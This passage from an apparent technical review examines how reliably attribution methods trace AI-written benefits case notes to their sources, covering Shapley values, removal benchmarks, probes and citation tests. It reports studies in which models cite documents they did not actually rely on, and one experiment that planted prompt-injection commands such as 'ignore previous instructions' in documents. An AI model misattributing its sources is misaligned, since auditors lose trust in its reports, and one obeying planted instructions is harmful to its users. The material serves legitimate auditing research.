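The theorem considers the worst possible model, so attribution scores might be more reliable for models that weren't trained to defeat them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets, training ten small networks on each. For a sample of inputs, they moved one feature up and down by a tenth of its range and checked whether the scores predicted how the output changed. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no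 better than guessing on images.

None of these networks generated text, and the theorem doesn't transfer directly to removing sentences from a file because it assumes a feature that can vary continuously, while a sentence is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to features with more than a few possible values, but that would still exclude features with only two.

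The same kind of failure still occurs with the three-sentence file. This example is inferred from the definitions, not taken from their paper. Suppose three models all gain 10 from having both A and B in the file, but use them differently.

| How the model uses A and B | Shapley values of A, B and C | Drop without A | Drop without A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 5, 5, 2 | 0 | 10 |
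| Each adds 5 | 5, 5, 2 | 5 | 10 |
| It needs both | 5, 5, 2 | 10 | 10 |

An auditor who sees only 5, 5 and 2 can't tell whether the model would still have produced the draft without the attendance sheet. The least-squares weights are also the same for all three models, but the intercepts differ, so the fitted formula predicts a rise of 14.5, 12 or 9.5 for the full file. The true rise is 12. In this example, an auditor with only the highlights couldn't tell the models apart, but could if the record also kept the intercept and the prediction error.

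### Asking the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also have a positive result, which is that a user who first decides exactly what to ask can often find the answer by querying the model. Their example is whether the output responds to a feature at all within some range. They assume that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. A response of size ε then can't hide in an arbitrarily narrow part of the range, so random queries will eventually find it. With n queries over a range of width δ, their test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

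1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a response of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of about 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially when several features can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels in a watermark, a sensitivity above 90% would take an estimated 20,000 queries.

An auditor may have a much narrower question about a case note, such as "Would the assistant still have written this sentence if the attendance sheet had been missing?" Leave-one-out is the right method for this question because it removes the sheet from the file and computes the probability of the original sentence. In the table above, removing A leaves a log-probability of −2, −7 or −12, which distinguishes the three models.

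The answer covers only the change that the auditor tried. It would be much harder to show that no rewording of the attendance sheet could alter the note, because language models have no useful value of L. A tiny edit, such as adding the word "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so even if a few hundred edits left the note unchanged, another could still alter it.

### When the model samples its output

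Shapley values are appealing largely because of the properties that follow from their formula. Efficiency is the game-theory name for completeness. Symmetry means that sources that contribute equally to every subset get equal scores, and the null-player property means that a source that never changes anything scores zero. All three assume that each subset of the file has one fixed value. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines what happens when the value comes from a freshly sampled output and can therefore vary.

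Efficiency is no longer guaranteed. The Shapley formula uses each intermediate subset more than once, with plus and minus signs that normally cancel because the subset's value is the same each time. Suppose a file has only sentences A and B, and the value is the similarity between a new draft and the original note. The formula uses the file containing only A twice, once when adding A to the empty file and once when adding B to A. If the first draft from that file has a similarity of 0.8 and the second 0.6, half the difference remains, so the scores add up to 0.1 too much even if every other pair of drafts matches.

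Naudot and colleagues show that symmetry and the null-player property hold only conditionally. A sentence scores zero if the measured outputs with and without it are identical for every subset of the other sentences. But when the model samples its output, these measurements will rarely be identical, even for a sentence with no influence. That sentence's score will average zero over many repetitions, but in any one record it will probably be a small positive or negative number.

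Storing the output for each subset and reusing it restores all three properties. It also hides the randomness, as Naudot and colleagues point out, because the scores add up perfectly for one set of draws. Running the whole procedure again, with new draws, would give different scores that also added up. Averaging several outputs per subset reduces the noise, but it doesn't restore efficiency if the software draws new samples each time the subset comes up. Storing each average and reusing it would reduce the noise and restore efficiency.

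These problems don't arise with a scalarizer based on the probability of the original sentence, which involves no sampling.

Even then, the properties are guaranteed only for the exact calculation. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes their failure under the approximations used in practice as the greatest unresolved issue in applying Shapley values. Which properties fail depends on the approximation. Sampling random orders of the sources keeps the total correct, because the changes within each order add up to the whole rise, but it can break symmetry. If A comes before B in seven of ten sampled orders, A scores 7 and B scores 3, although the two sentences are interchangeable. Naudot and colleagues also prove that using only a sliding window of neighbouring sources can break both efficiency and symmetry. The zeros that L-SHAP gives to duplicates on distant pages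 break efficiency in the same way, leaving the total 10 short.

Statisticians can estimate the error from sampling orders or subsets. *Shapley Values* (2025) derives the distribution of this error for a fixed value function, so the result doesn't cover variation in the model's output. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) audits a prompt with 49 components by sampling 1,000 orders, and states that its intervals reflect only the choice of orders, because it scored each prompt once. An interval beside a score in the benefits record could be similarly narrow and still leave out differences between drafts.

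### When equally good models disagree

So far the model has stayed the same, but providers replace their models. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when models perform equally well but use interchangeable features differently, no ranking of those features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do, a stable ranking is the same for every model, and a complete ranking decides every pair without ties. "Complete" here does not refer to scores adding up.

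The proof is four lines long. Suppose two models are equally good, but one relies more on income than on the debt-to-income ratio, and the other relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking must place one of these features above the other, say income. A stable ranking must use the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that relies more on the ratio.

This follows almost directly from the definitions, because a single ranking can't match two models that disagree. The more substantive question is how often models disagree. Caraker and colleagues argue that disagreement is unavoidable when features are correlated and equally important, and training is random with no built-in preference between them. They trained 50 models on breast cancer data and found that the ranking of two tumour size measurements, which had a correlation of 0.98, flipped between models 48% of the time,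 close to the 50% expected by chance. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose ranking flipped more than 10% of the time.

Correlation between features wasn't enough to make their rankings unstable. A lending dataset had three correlated pairs but no unstable rankings, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. Some of the instability in the breast cancer data came from changing the test set along with the model. With the test set fixed, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

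Their remedy is to average the scores over many models and report a tie where the features can't be separated. They recommend at least 25 models, which they say brings the flip rate below 1%. On the breast cancer pair, however, averages of 25 models still flipped about 30% of the time. The rate reached zero at 50, but they had only 50 models to draw from, so that figure is weak evidence. The preprint also has errors outside its proof, such as the claim that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist. Shapley values have both properties.

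The theorem does not rule out a faithful ranking of sources for one fixed language model. Caraker and colleagues list a single deterministic model among the exceptions, and the ranking doesn't have to match any other model. If sentences A and B tie, the tie reflects how this model uses them.

On changes of version, they warn that any change to a training pipeline can produce a model that ranks features differently. Their proofs and main experiments concern models that make predictions from tables, so applying the warning to an assistant that writes notes is an inference. Suppose last year's version of the assistant relied on the attendance sheet and this year's relies on the letter, but both write "The claimant missed two appointments." An auditor who computes scores with the new version could get a faithful explanation of that version, but it would be wrong about the note in the file, which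 the old version wrote.

How often this happens has to be measured, because the argument from symmetry doesn't carry over. An attendance sheet and a letter differ in position, format and wording, and training may well favour one of them. Caraker and colleagues ran a small test on DistilBERT, a language model that reads text but doesn't generate it. They fine-tuned it five times with different random seeds and ranked words by how much attention they received. The order of 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs flipped more than 10% of the time, and "not" and "bad" swapped places 40% of the time. They call this suggestive evidence rather than an extension of the theorem, and attention weights are a doubtful measure of influence.

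### Training a model to be attributable

All of these results concern models that were not trained to be explainable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs, treats this as the underlying problem. It counts an explanation as faithful only if its parts, their labels, and the changes a user can make to those parts are all tied to the computation that produces the output. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect this.

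There is a specific objection to each common method. Feature attribution often measures sensitivity to small changes, which may differ from the effect of a change that a person would care about. A probe, a small classifier that looks for information inside a model, can find it without showing that the model uses it. Sparse autoencoders break the model's internal activity into simpler features, but a feature can help reconstruct that activity without causing anything. A written chain of reasoning can be plausible yet unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

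Their alternative is Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. It learned by reconstructing text with some tokens masked, so a mask is a familiar input that means "no information here". This deals with a weakness of ablation in ordinary models, which may behave oddly when given a file full of gaps. The model also has a layer of labelled concepts near its output. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and an unlabelled remainder. To train this layer, Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to annotate over a trillion tokens.

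The exact sum matters because linear models are an exception to the impossibility theorem. If a concept contributes 3 to the score of "missed", removing only that contribution from the layer lowers the score by 3. Users can also turn a concept up or down and see how the text changes.

The loss in performance seems modest. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues report average benchmark results within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In their experiments, the loss did not grow with model size, and their measures of interpretability improved. However, the developer was evaluating its own model, and the largest one it trained is small by current standards.

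The guarantee covers only the step from the concepts to the next token, where the sum is exact. It doesn't establish which sentence in the claimant's file activated a concept, or that the concept's label describes it correctly. Part of the prediction also passes through the unlabelled remainder. Masking doesn't solve the problem of duplicates either. If the benefits office drafted its notes with an ordinary model, running the file through Steerling-8B would explain only what Steerling-8B does with it.

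## Benchmarks that remove parts of the input

The impossibility proofs concern worst cases, so they don't establish how well attribution scores work on ordinary models. Researchers usually test this by removing the sources with the highest scores and checking whether the model becomes less likely to produce the same text. If the attendance sheet led the assistant to write "The claimant missed two appointments", removing the sheet should make that sentence less likely.

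### What the tests measure

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the basic measure the top-k log-probability drop:

top-k drop = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without the k highest-scoring sources)

This is the leave-one-out formula with k sources removed together, so a large drop means the method found sources whose joint removal matters. A drop of 2 makes the text about 7 times less likely, and a drop of 10 makes it about 22,000 times less likely.

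The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores, including the low ones. The tester makes several altered files with random sentences missing and predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores of the sentences that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured probabilities:

LDS = ρ( {f(v₁), …, f(vₘ)}, {τ·v₁, …, τ·vₘ} )

Here vᵢ lists the sentences present in altered file i, f(vᵢ) is the probability of the original text given that file, τ·vᵢ is the sum of the scores of those sentences, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. An LDS of 1 means the summed scores rank the altered files in the same order as the probabilities do, and an LDS of 0 means the two rankings are uncorrelated.

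The three-sentence file from earlier shows how these measures can disagree. Sentences A and B both report the missed appointments, and either one raises the log-probability by 10. Sentence C raises it by 2.

| Scores for A, B and C | Drop at k = 1 | Drop at k = 2 | LDS over all eight versions of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Shapley or least squares: 5, 5, 2 | 0 | 10 | 0.81 |

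No method can beat leave-one-out at k = 1, because its scores are the drops that this test measures. At k = 2, ranking by leave-one-out removes C and one of the duplicates, while ranking by Shapley scores removes both duplicates. The LDS also gives the auditor a little information that the scores lack. The same scores of 5, 5 and 2 would have an LDS of 1 if A and B each added 5, but 0.81 whether the model needed only one of the two sentences or both. The LDS therefore shows that the effects don't simply add, but not which of those two cases applies.

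Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test a selected set of sources, such as the highlighted sentences in the benefits record. The tester gives the model only the selected sources, then everything except them. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, define

sufficiency = F(output from the selected sources alone, y)

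comprehensiveness = F(output from the other sources, y)

gap = sufficiency − comprehensiveness

where F measures how much of the original sentence y survives, from 0 to 1. In this version, good highlights have high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness. Other papers define comprehensiveness as the size of the change, so that high values are good, and a log that gives only "comprehensiveness: 0.9" could mean either.

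F can be the share of the rise in log-probability that remains. In the example, highlighting only A gives a sufficiency of 10/12, or 0.83, but B and C without A preserve the full rise, so the gap is −0.17. Highlighting both A and B gives a gap of 0.67. Highlighting the whole file gives a perfect gap of 1 but explains nothing, so the gap is fair only for comparing methods that select similar amounts of text.

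### Results from 2024 and 2025

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a whole Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news articles to summarise. For each sentence of a response, they measured the LDS and the drop at k = 1, 3 and 5. With 32 altered files, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient size and embedding similarity. Using up to 256 files could improve it further.

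Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on news summaries and on questions about a paragraph, using models with 306 million, 770 million and 20 billion parameters. They called the largest through a service that returned only text. They evaluated the scores with perturbation curves, which track how the output changes as the tester removes parts of the input in order of their scores. MExGen gave its highest scores to influential parts of the input more often than two existing methods, PartitionSHAP and a version of LIME from the Captum library. The comparison was careful, because the existing methods had at least as many model runs as MExGen, and the LIME version scored the same sentences and phrases. The 2025 published version also reports that MExGen's explanations were more faithful than those written by language models.

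Zhao and Shan (2024) tested ReAGent, a method that replaces random words in the input with a second language model's guesses and records how much the prediction changes. They used six models with about 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters and three tasks: completing a sentence with a word that an earlier word suggests (such as "Tokyo" after "Japan"), answering "why" questions about short stories, and continuing biographies. They reported that ReAGent was consistently more faithful than seven other methods, but their inputs averaged 35 to 50 tokens, about the length of one entry in a case file.

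In December 2025, Walker and Ewetz evaluated CAGE, the method that traces influence through text already written. They compared the usual scores from five attribution methods with the scores after CAGE had added the indirect routes. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters listed facts from a prompt, solved arithmetic word problems and answered questions that need several steps. The test blanked out the prompt's sentences one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the curve of the output's probability. A smaller area is better because it means the probability fell early.

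CAGE had the better average in all 80 comparisons that the paper reports in full. The mean gain was 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two tasks, with individual gains from under 1% to 37%. The 40% average gain in the abstract is for a different measure, attribution coverage. This counts how many of an arithmetic problem's original sentences receive a roughly equal share of the credit after irrelevant sentences are inserted. The paper does not compare CAGE with ContextCite or MExGen, so these results can't show which of the three is best.

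### Grading a removal method by removal

One of the five methods in the CAGE tests replaces a sentence with end-of-text markers and records how far the probability of the output falls. The test then replaces sentences with the same markers and measures the same fall. On the multi-step questions with Llama 3 8B, this method scored better than Integrated Gradients without CAGE, with a smaller area of 0.341 compared with 0.474. It may be better at finding influential sentences, but the test also largely repeats the method's own measurement. On the arithmetic problems with the two Qwen models, the removal method again had the smaller area, but Integrated Gradients had about twice its attribution coverage. Coverage is also biased, because it gives a lower score to a method that correctly reports unequal influence.

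ContextCite has a similar advantage on the LDS. It fits its formula to files with random sentences deleted, and the LDS tests predictions about more files of that kind. Methods based on attention weights or gradients use only the complete file, but the LDS still scores them on how well they predict the effect of deleting sentences.

Rezaee and colleagues call this circular evaluation, and their results show how much the choice of measure matters. Their method, ESCI, is for services that return text without probabilities. It trains a small stand-in model on a service's prompts and responses to assign low "energy" to matching pairs and high energy to mismatched ones. A second small network is then trained to pick the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen sentence of the response. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B wrote biographies from lists of facts. The table shows the gap between sufficiency and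 comprehensiveness under three versions of F.

| How the method selects sentences | Entailment | Embedding similarity | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, using text output only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words with the output | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Asking Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Word matching compares the facts with the biography without using the model, yet it has by far the largest gap under log-probability. It finds facts that corroborate the biography, and in this task those are likely to be the facts that caused the output, because Llama was instructed to use only the supplied facts. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a method can distinguish corroboration from cause in a case file.

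Rezaee and colleagues prefer the entailment measure, in which another model judges whether the new text implies the original sentence. This avoids rewarding exact wording, but their version removes the "neutral" option, so the judging model must choose between entailment and contradiction. A new biography that only omits a fact therefore won't necessarily score near zero. The paper's conclusion that ESCI beats the models' own explanations under this measure holds for Llama but not for Gemma-2-9B. When Gemma-2-9B wrote the biographies, the sentences it chose had a gap of 0.289, compared with 0.228 for ESCI's.

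ESCI's main advantage is that, once trained, it can score prompts without querying the service. Training took 20,000 queries, while text-only LIME used 1,000 per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. The drawback for an auditor is that if the provider changed its model, ESCI would keep producing scores learned from the old one until someone retrained it.

### Scores that keep more of the text

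To keep the input closer to normal text, soft tests mask words at random instead of deleting them. Masking a word sets its embedding to zero, and the word's score determines how likely this is. A word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept in the sufficiency test and a 20% chance in the comprehensiveness test.

The version for generated text compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after masking, using the Hellinger distance:

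H = (1/√2) × √[ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √p′ᵢ)² ]

where pᵢ and p′ᵢ are the probabilities of token i before and after. H is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. The scores are then

Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀

Soft-NC = H_remove / H₀

where H₀ is the distance after masking everything, H_keep is the distance when high-scoring words tend to survive, and H_remove is the distance when they tend to disappear. NS stands for normalised sufficiency and NC for normalised comprehensiveness. High values are good for both.

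A method that gives every word a high score keeps nearly the whole input in the sufficiency test, so the output hardly changes. Huang and Chan (2026) measured this effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Random scores kept an average of 80 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, while four gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.086 to 0.089. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, beat random scores, with a Soft-NS of 0.138 and an average of 62 words kept.

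Their correction makes every method keep the same share of the input. It raises each score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where sᵢ is the score of word i and m is the number of words. Suppose one method gives two words 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.7. They agree on the order, but the second keeps 80% of the words on average and the first keeps 50%. With α at about 3.4, the second method's scores become 0.70 and 0.30, and both methods keep half. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

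This changes the comparison considerably. Across five datasets, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both Llama and a second model, Mistral-7B. Grad-ELLM ranked seventh of nine for both models, and ReAGent ranked eighth, just above random. Huang and Chan ran ReAGent with reduced settings to save computation, so this was not a full test of the method.

The corrected comprehensiveness results are harder to interpret. Grad-ELLM had the best average for both models, but for one the lead was only 0.520 to 0.517. For the other, a single dataset had values several times larger than the rest, and without it Grad-ELLM would rank fourth. Random scores came first on one dataset of short film reviews. Huang and Chan also found that attribution methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. They can't tell whether the models needed the extra context or the methods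 had put the top words in the wrong order.

Earlier results from uncorrected soft tests should therefore be read with caution. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) used the sum of Soft-NS and Soft-NC to compare ten methods on six models. The Noiser method, which adds noise to each word's embedding, scored by far the highest. Two attention-based methods scored worse than random on average when completing factual sentences, and they call such results unfaithful. But in Huang and Chan's film reviews, attention kept 17 words, while random kept 80. If something similar happened in the Noiser comparison, attention scored lower partly because less text was left.

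### What a log entry can claim

These tests are useful because they check a prediction about the model. If the scores imply that removing two sentences will make the draft much less likely, anyone with the model and the file can remove them and measure the change. The result doesn't depend on whether the highlights look sensible to a caseworker, and a method can clearly fail, as random selection did in the biography test.

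Circularity is a problem when someone uses a good benchmark result to claim that a method has found everything the model relied on, but not when an auditor only wants to know the effect of removing a particular source.

Some evidence also comes from outside the removal tests. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted hostile instructions in documents, such as commands to ignore previous instructions. When the attack worked, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is an easy case because one passage controlled the whole response. In another test, Llama-3-8B judged the accuracy of its own answers better when it saw only the sources ContextCite had ranked highest than when it saw the full context.

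Benchmark results don't establish that the highlights in a particular record are correct. They are averages over other texts, mostly from models that are small by current standards, and which of two methods ranks higher can depend on the measure. The benefits office can, however, run the test on the disputed sentence itself. For the three-sentence file, it could write in the log: "With this model version, deleting both highlighted sentences lowered the log-probability of 'The claimant missed two appointments' from −2 to −12." This takes one extra run, and an auditor with the same model can check the result. Removing the same number of randomly chosen sentences would show whether the drop is unusual for that file.

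To claim in an entry that the scores also predict the effects of other removals, the office would need an LDS for this file, calculated on altered versions that the method did not use to produce the scores. If the service returns only text, the office can instead report how many new drafts, out of a stated number, still mentioned the missed appointments after the deletion. None of these tests is enough to support the statement "The assistant based this sentence on the highlighted passages."

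## Experiments in which the true source is known

Removal tests measure how deleting a sentence changes the output, but they provide no independent record of where the model got its statement. Some researchers have created such a record, either by controlling what a model learned in training or by planting words in a document and checking whether the model cites them.

In-weight knowledge is a particular problem for removal methods. Suppose the benefits note says, "Claimants must report a change of address within 14 days", and the file contains a leaflet with that rule, but the model also learned the rule in training. The leaflet then scores about zero, as would a leaflet on an unrelated subject.

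### Teaching a model some of the passages

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, three researchers at Aalto University created this overlap on purpose. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B (trained them further) on a set of cybersecurity texts. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions, each with six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts they had held back. The dataset has 1,987 questions and records which set each passage came from.

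The researchers searched both sets of texts using each question and its correct answer as the query. They had GPT-4o rate the ten best matches from each set and kept the top three from each. GPT-4o then combined the six passages, in shuffled order, into one smooth document without adding facts.

Without any passages, Llama's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% after fine-tuning, and the smaller Qwen model's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%. However, the source labels are not fully reliable. Before fine-tuning, both models scored above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they already knew some of the material, perhaps including some of the held-back passages. The researchers also write at one point that the questions and correct answers came from the training set. If so, a model could have memorised an answer without learning it from the passages that the dataset treats as its source.

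They tested four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, the fast version of leave-one-out. A third, TracLLM, repeatedly splits the context in half and continues with the highest-scoring parts. A passage's score is either the effect of adding it to an empty context or twice the effect of removing it from the full context, whichever is larger. In the three-sentence file from earlier, the duplicates A and B would each score 10 and the minor note C would score 4, so TracLLM would catch the duplicates, which leave-one-out misses. The fourth, TokenShapley, compares the model's internal representations of the response and the context instead of using the response's probability, and divides the credit using Shapley values.

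The first metric checks each method's ranking on the original model, before fine-tuning. It uses accuracy on the questions instead of the probability of a text:

utility = (accuracy with only the top k passages − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

impact = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top k) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

score = √(utility × impact)

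For example, suppose a model gets 40% right with no passages, 60% with all six, 55% with only the top passage and 58% with the other five. The utility is 0.75 because the top passage alone gives most of the improvement, but the impact is only 0.10 because the model does almost as well without it. The score is therefore about 0.27.

TracLLM had the best score in seven of nine combinations of model and k. On Qwen3-32B, its top three passages alone produced the whole gain in accuracy, but removing them lost only 44% of that gain, presumably because the other three passages contained much of the same information.

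The second metric compares a method's rankings before and after fine-tuning. It uses rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the top of the list:

agreement = (1 − ρ) Σ ρ^(d−1) × (share of the top d passages that both rankings include)

where the sum runs over d = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The researchers set ρ to 0.5, so agreement on the first passage counts for half of the result and agreement on the first two counts for a quarter. The results ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two random orders of six passages would average about 0.32, so the lowest results were hardly better than chance.

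Some of this disagreement may have causes other than overlapping knowledge. Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways, and ContextCite's scores also depend on which random removals it makes. A comparison with models fine-tuned on unrelated text would show how much change to expect without the overlap. But the scores moved in the direction we would expect from overlap. After fine-tuning, they shifted lower for the three methods that use the probability of the response and changed only slightly for TokenShapley.

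TokenShapley is stable but scored poorly on other measures. On Llama, its top-ranked passage scored only 0.16 on the first metric. In a separate test on questions that require several documents, its linear datamodeling score was 0.12, while ContextCite's was 0.87. The researchers therefore combine the first two metrics in a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. TracLLM had the best average on this combined measure, despite its unstable rankings.

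The last metric tests whether the scores can be used to tell which passages the model learned from during fine-tuning and which were new to it. The methods don't label passages this way, so the researchers added rules that do. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as new if it gets at least a sixth of the total positive score. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule also depends on how well the model can produce the answer without the context. The best result was 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Changing the cutoff would not have helped, because the scores on the two smaller models were about equally uninformative at every cutoff.

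This test was nearly impossible to pass. It included only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages and the original model could not, so removing a passage should make little difference, whether or not the model had seen it before. The labels also record where a passage came from, not what caused the answer. The result is good evidence that an auditor can't use these scores to tell whether a statement came from the file or from training, but weaker evidence that the scores mismeasure the effect of removing a passage.

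### When zero is the right score

Cohen-Wang and colleagues want a source's score to reflect how much the response would change without it. By that standard, the leaflet's score should be zero, because the model would have written the rule anyway.

The Aalto researchers accept part of this. They distinguish whether the text of a passage contributes to a response from whether the knowledge in it does. Removing the passage tests only the contribution of the text. They argue that a passage that supports a correct answer should keep its high score even if the model could have given the answer without it. A score defined this way is closer to a measure of corroboration.

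An auditor may instead want to know whether the model used the leaflet when it wrote this note, and a removal score of zero doesn't show whether it did. The office can truthfully record that removing the leaflet did not change the probability of the sentence, but not that the model ignored it.

A model is very unlikely to have learned in training that a particular claimant missed two appointments, so an attribution score of zero for the attendance sheet probably has another cause, such as a duplicate in the file or the sample note in the office's instructions. Knowledge from training is a more likely explanation when the statement concerns benefit rules, medical facts or anything else that many public documents repeat.

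An auditor can also change the fact instead of removing it. If the auditor edits the leaflet to say 21 days and the new draft also says 21, the model can take the rule from the file. But this doesn't prove that it did so originally, when the leaflet and its training agreed. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) make this objection in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* to earlier experiments that set a passage against a model's memory. Such experiments don't distinguish the source of an answer from the way the model resolves a conflict.

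### Looking for the source inside the model

Brink and colleagues built a dataset that avoids these conflicts. They first tested whether a model could name a person, place or thing from memory, using three kinds of prompt. If it succeeded on any of them, they deleted every mention of the name from a Wikipedia passage, so the model had to recall it. If it failed on all three, they left the name in the passage, so the model had to read it there. This produced roughly 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

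They then trained a probe on the model's internal activity while it answered. The simpler of their two main versions computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is a weighted average of the vectors from the model's layers, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability that the answer came from memory. The best probes had a macro-F1, which averages performance over the two classes, of about 0.95 to 0.96 out of 1. Classifiers that saw only the wording of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.68. The wording therefore gave away part of the answer, but the internal activity contained much more information about the source.

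The leaflet is a harder case because both sources are available. To study this kind of case, Brink and colleagues used questions that the models could answer from memory and supplied a paragraph that also contained the answer. The probe attributed 87.1% of the responses to the paragraph. If this is right, models usually take a fact from the context even when they could answer from memory, and they have often used the context even when its removal score is zero.

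But no one knows the true source of these answers, so the 87.1% figure depends on the probe's accuracy. When the paragraph was unrelated to the question, the probe correctly attributed 92% of answers to memory. When an unrelated paragraph contained the words of the answer, the probe's performance fell to 0.724, and the more complex version's to 0.541, close to guessing. The probe therefore responds partly to the presence of those words. They are also present whenever the paragraph answers the question, so the 87.1% may be too high.

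Errors were also up to about 70% more likely when a model needed to answer from memory but relied on an unrelated paragraph, and about 30% more likely when it failed to use a relevant one. Many answers were wrong even when the model had used the appropriate source, so an auditor could not conclude from a correct attribution that the statement is true.

A probe has one advantage for record-keeping: it reads the run that produced the text, while removal needs another run with a different file. An office that hosts its own model could store the probe's result with the draft, but it would need a new probe for each model. Brink and colleagues also report that the method works poorly when the answer contains no clear name to examine, as is the case for much of a case note.

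### Planting words to move a citation

Researchers can test citations more directly because the cited sources appear in the model's output. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* defines a citation as faithful if the retrieved document it refers to supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. By this definition, adding irrelevant text should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

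The paper tests this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The researchers gave the model real user questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with five documents for each question. Command R+ attaches citations to short phrases and can cite several documents for one phrase. The researchers took a cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, and added it to the end of another document. Then they ran the model again and checked whether it now cited that document for the same phrase.

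Suppose the answer is that the emperor penguin is the biggest penguin, and the researchers add "Emperor penguin" to a document about something else. The document still contains no information about penguin size. If the model cites it, the researchers take this as a sign of post-rationalization.

When the researchers added the phrase to a document that the model had considered relevant but not cited, the model cited the altered document in 57% of cases. It did so in 55% of cases for documents it had already cited for something else, and in 12% for random documents. The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. Because the researchers had altered the documents to attract a citation, the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary citations point to documents the model didn't use.

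In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, a September 2026 paper, two researchers at Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is much smaller than Command R+. They told the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each sentence, they copied the four consecutive words with the most characters into another passage.

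In one case, the model wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

New answers can differ in wording, so the researchers looked for the sentence most similar to the original and checked whether that sentence cited the altered passage. They also added a control that the earlier study lacked, which is the rate at which the model cites the same passage without the planted words:

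attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

The control rate is zero by design for relevant passages that the sentence had not cited, because removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the original answer did not cite that passage for that sentence. The attributable rates were therefore the same as the raw rates.

| Dataset | Citations that moved | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
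|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4 to 17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2 to 12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8 to 18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8 to 3.9% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages, while RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers. The researchers can't tell which difference explains the lower rate. A benefits office therefore can't assume that any of these rates applies to its own files.

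The zero control rate assumes that the same prompt always gives the same answer, because the researchers inferred the control result for these passages without running the model again. They took the most probable token at each step, but the Feynman test showed that repeated runs can differ even then, so some citations, though probably few, might have moved anyway. In another version of the test, the researchers replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question and did run the control. Without planted words, the models cited the replacement passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.

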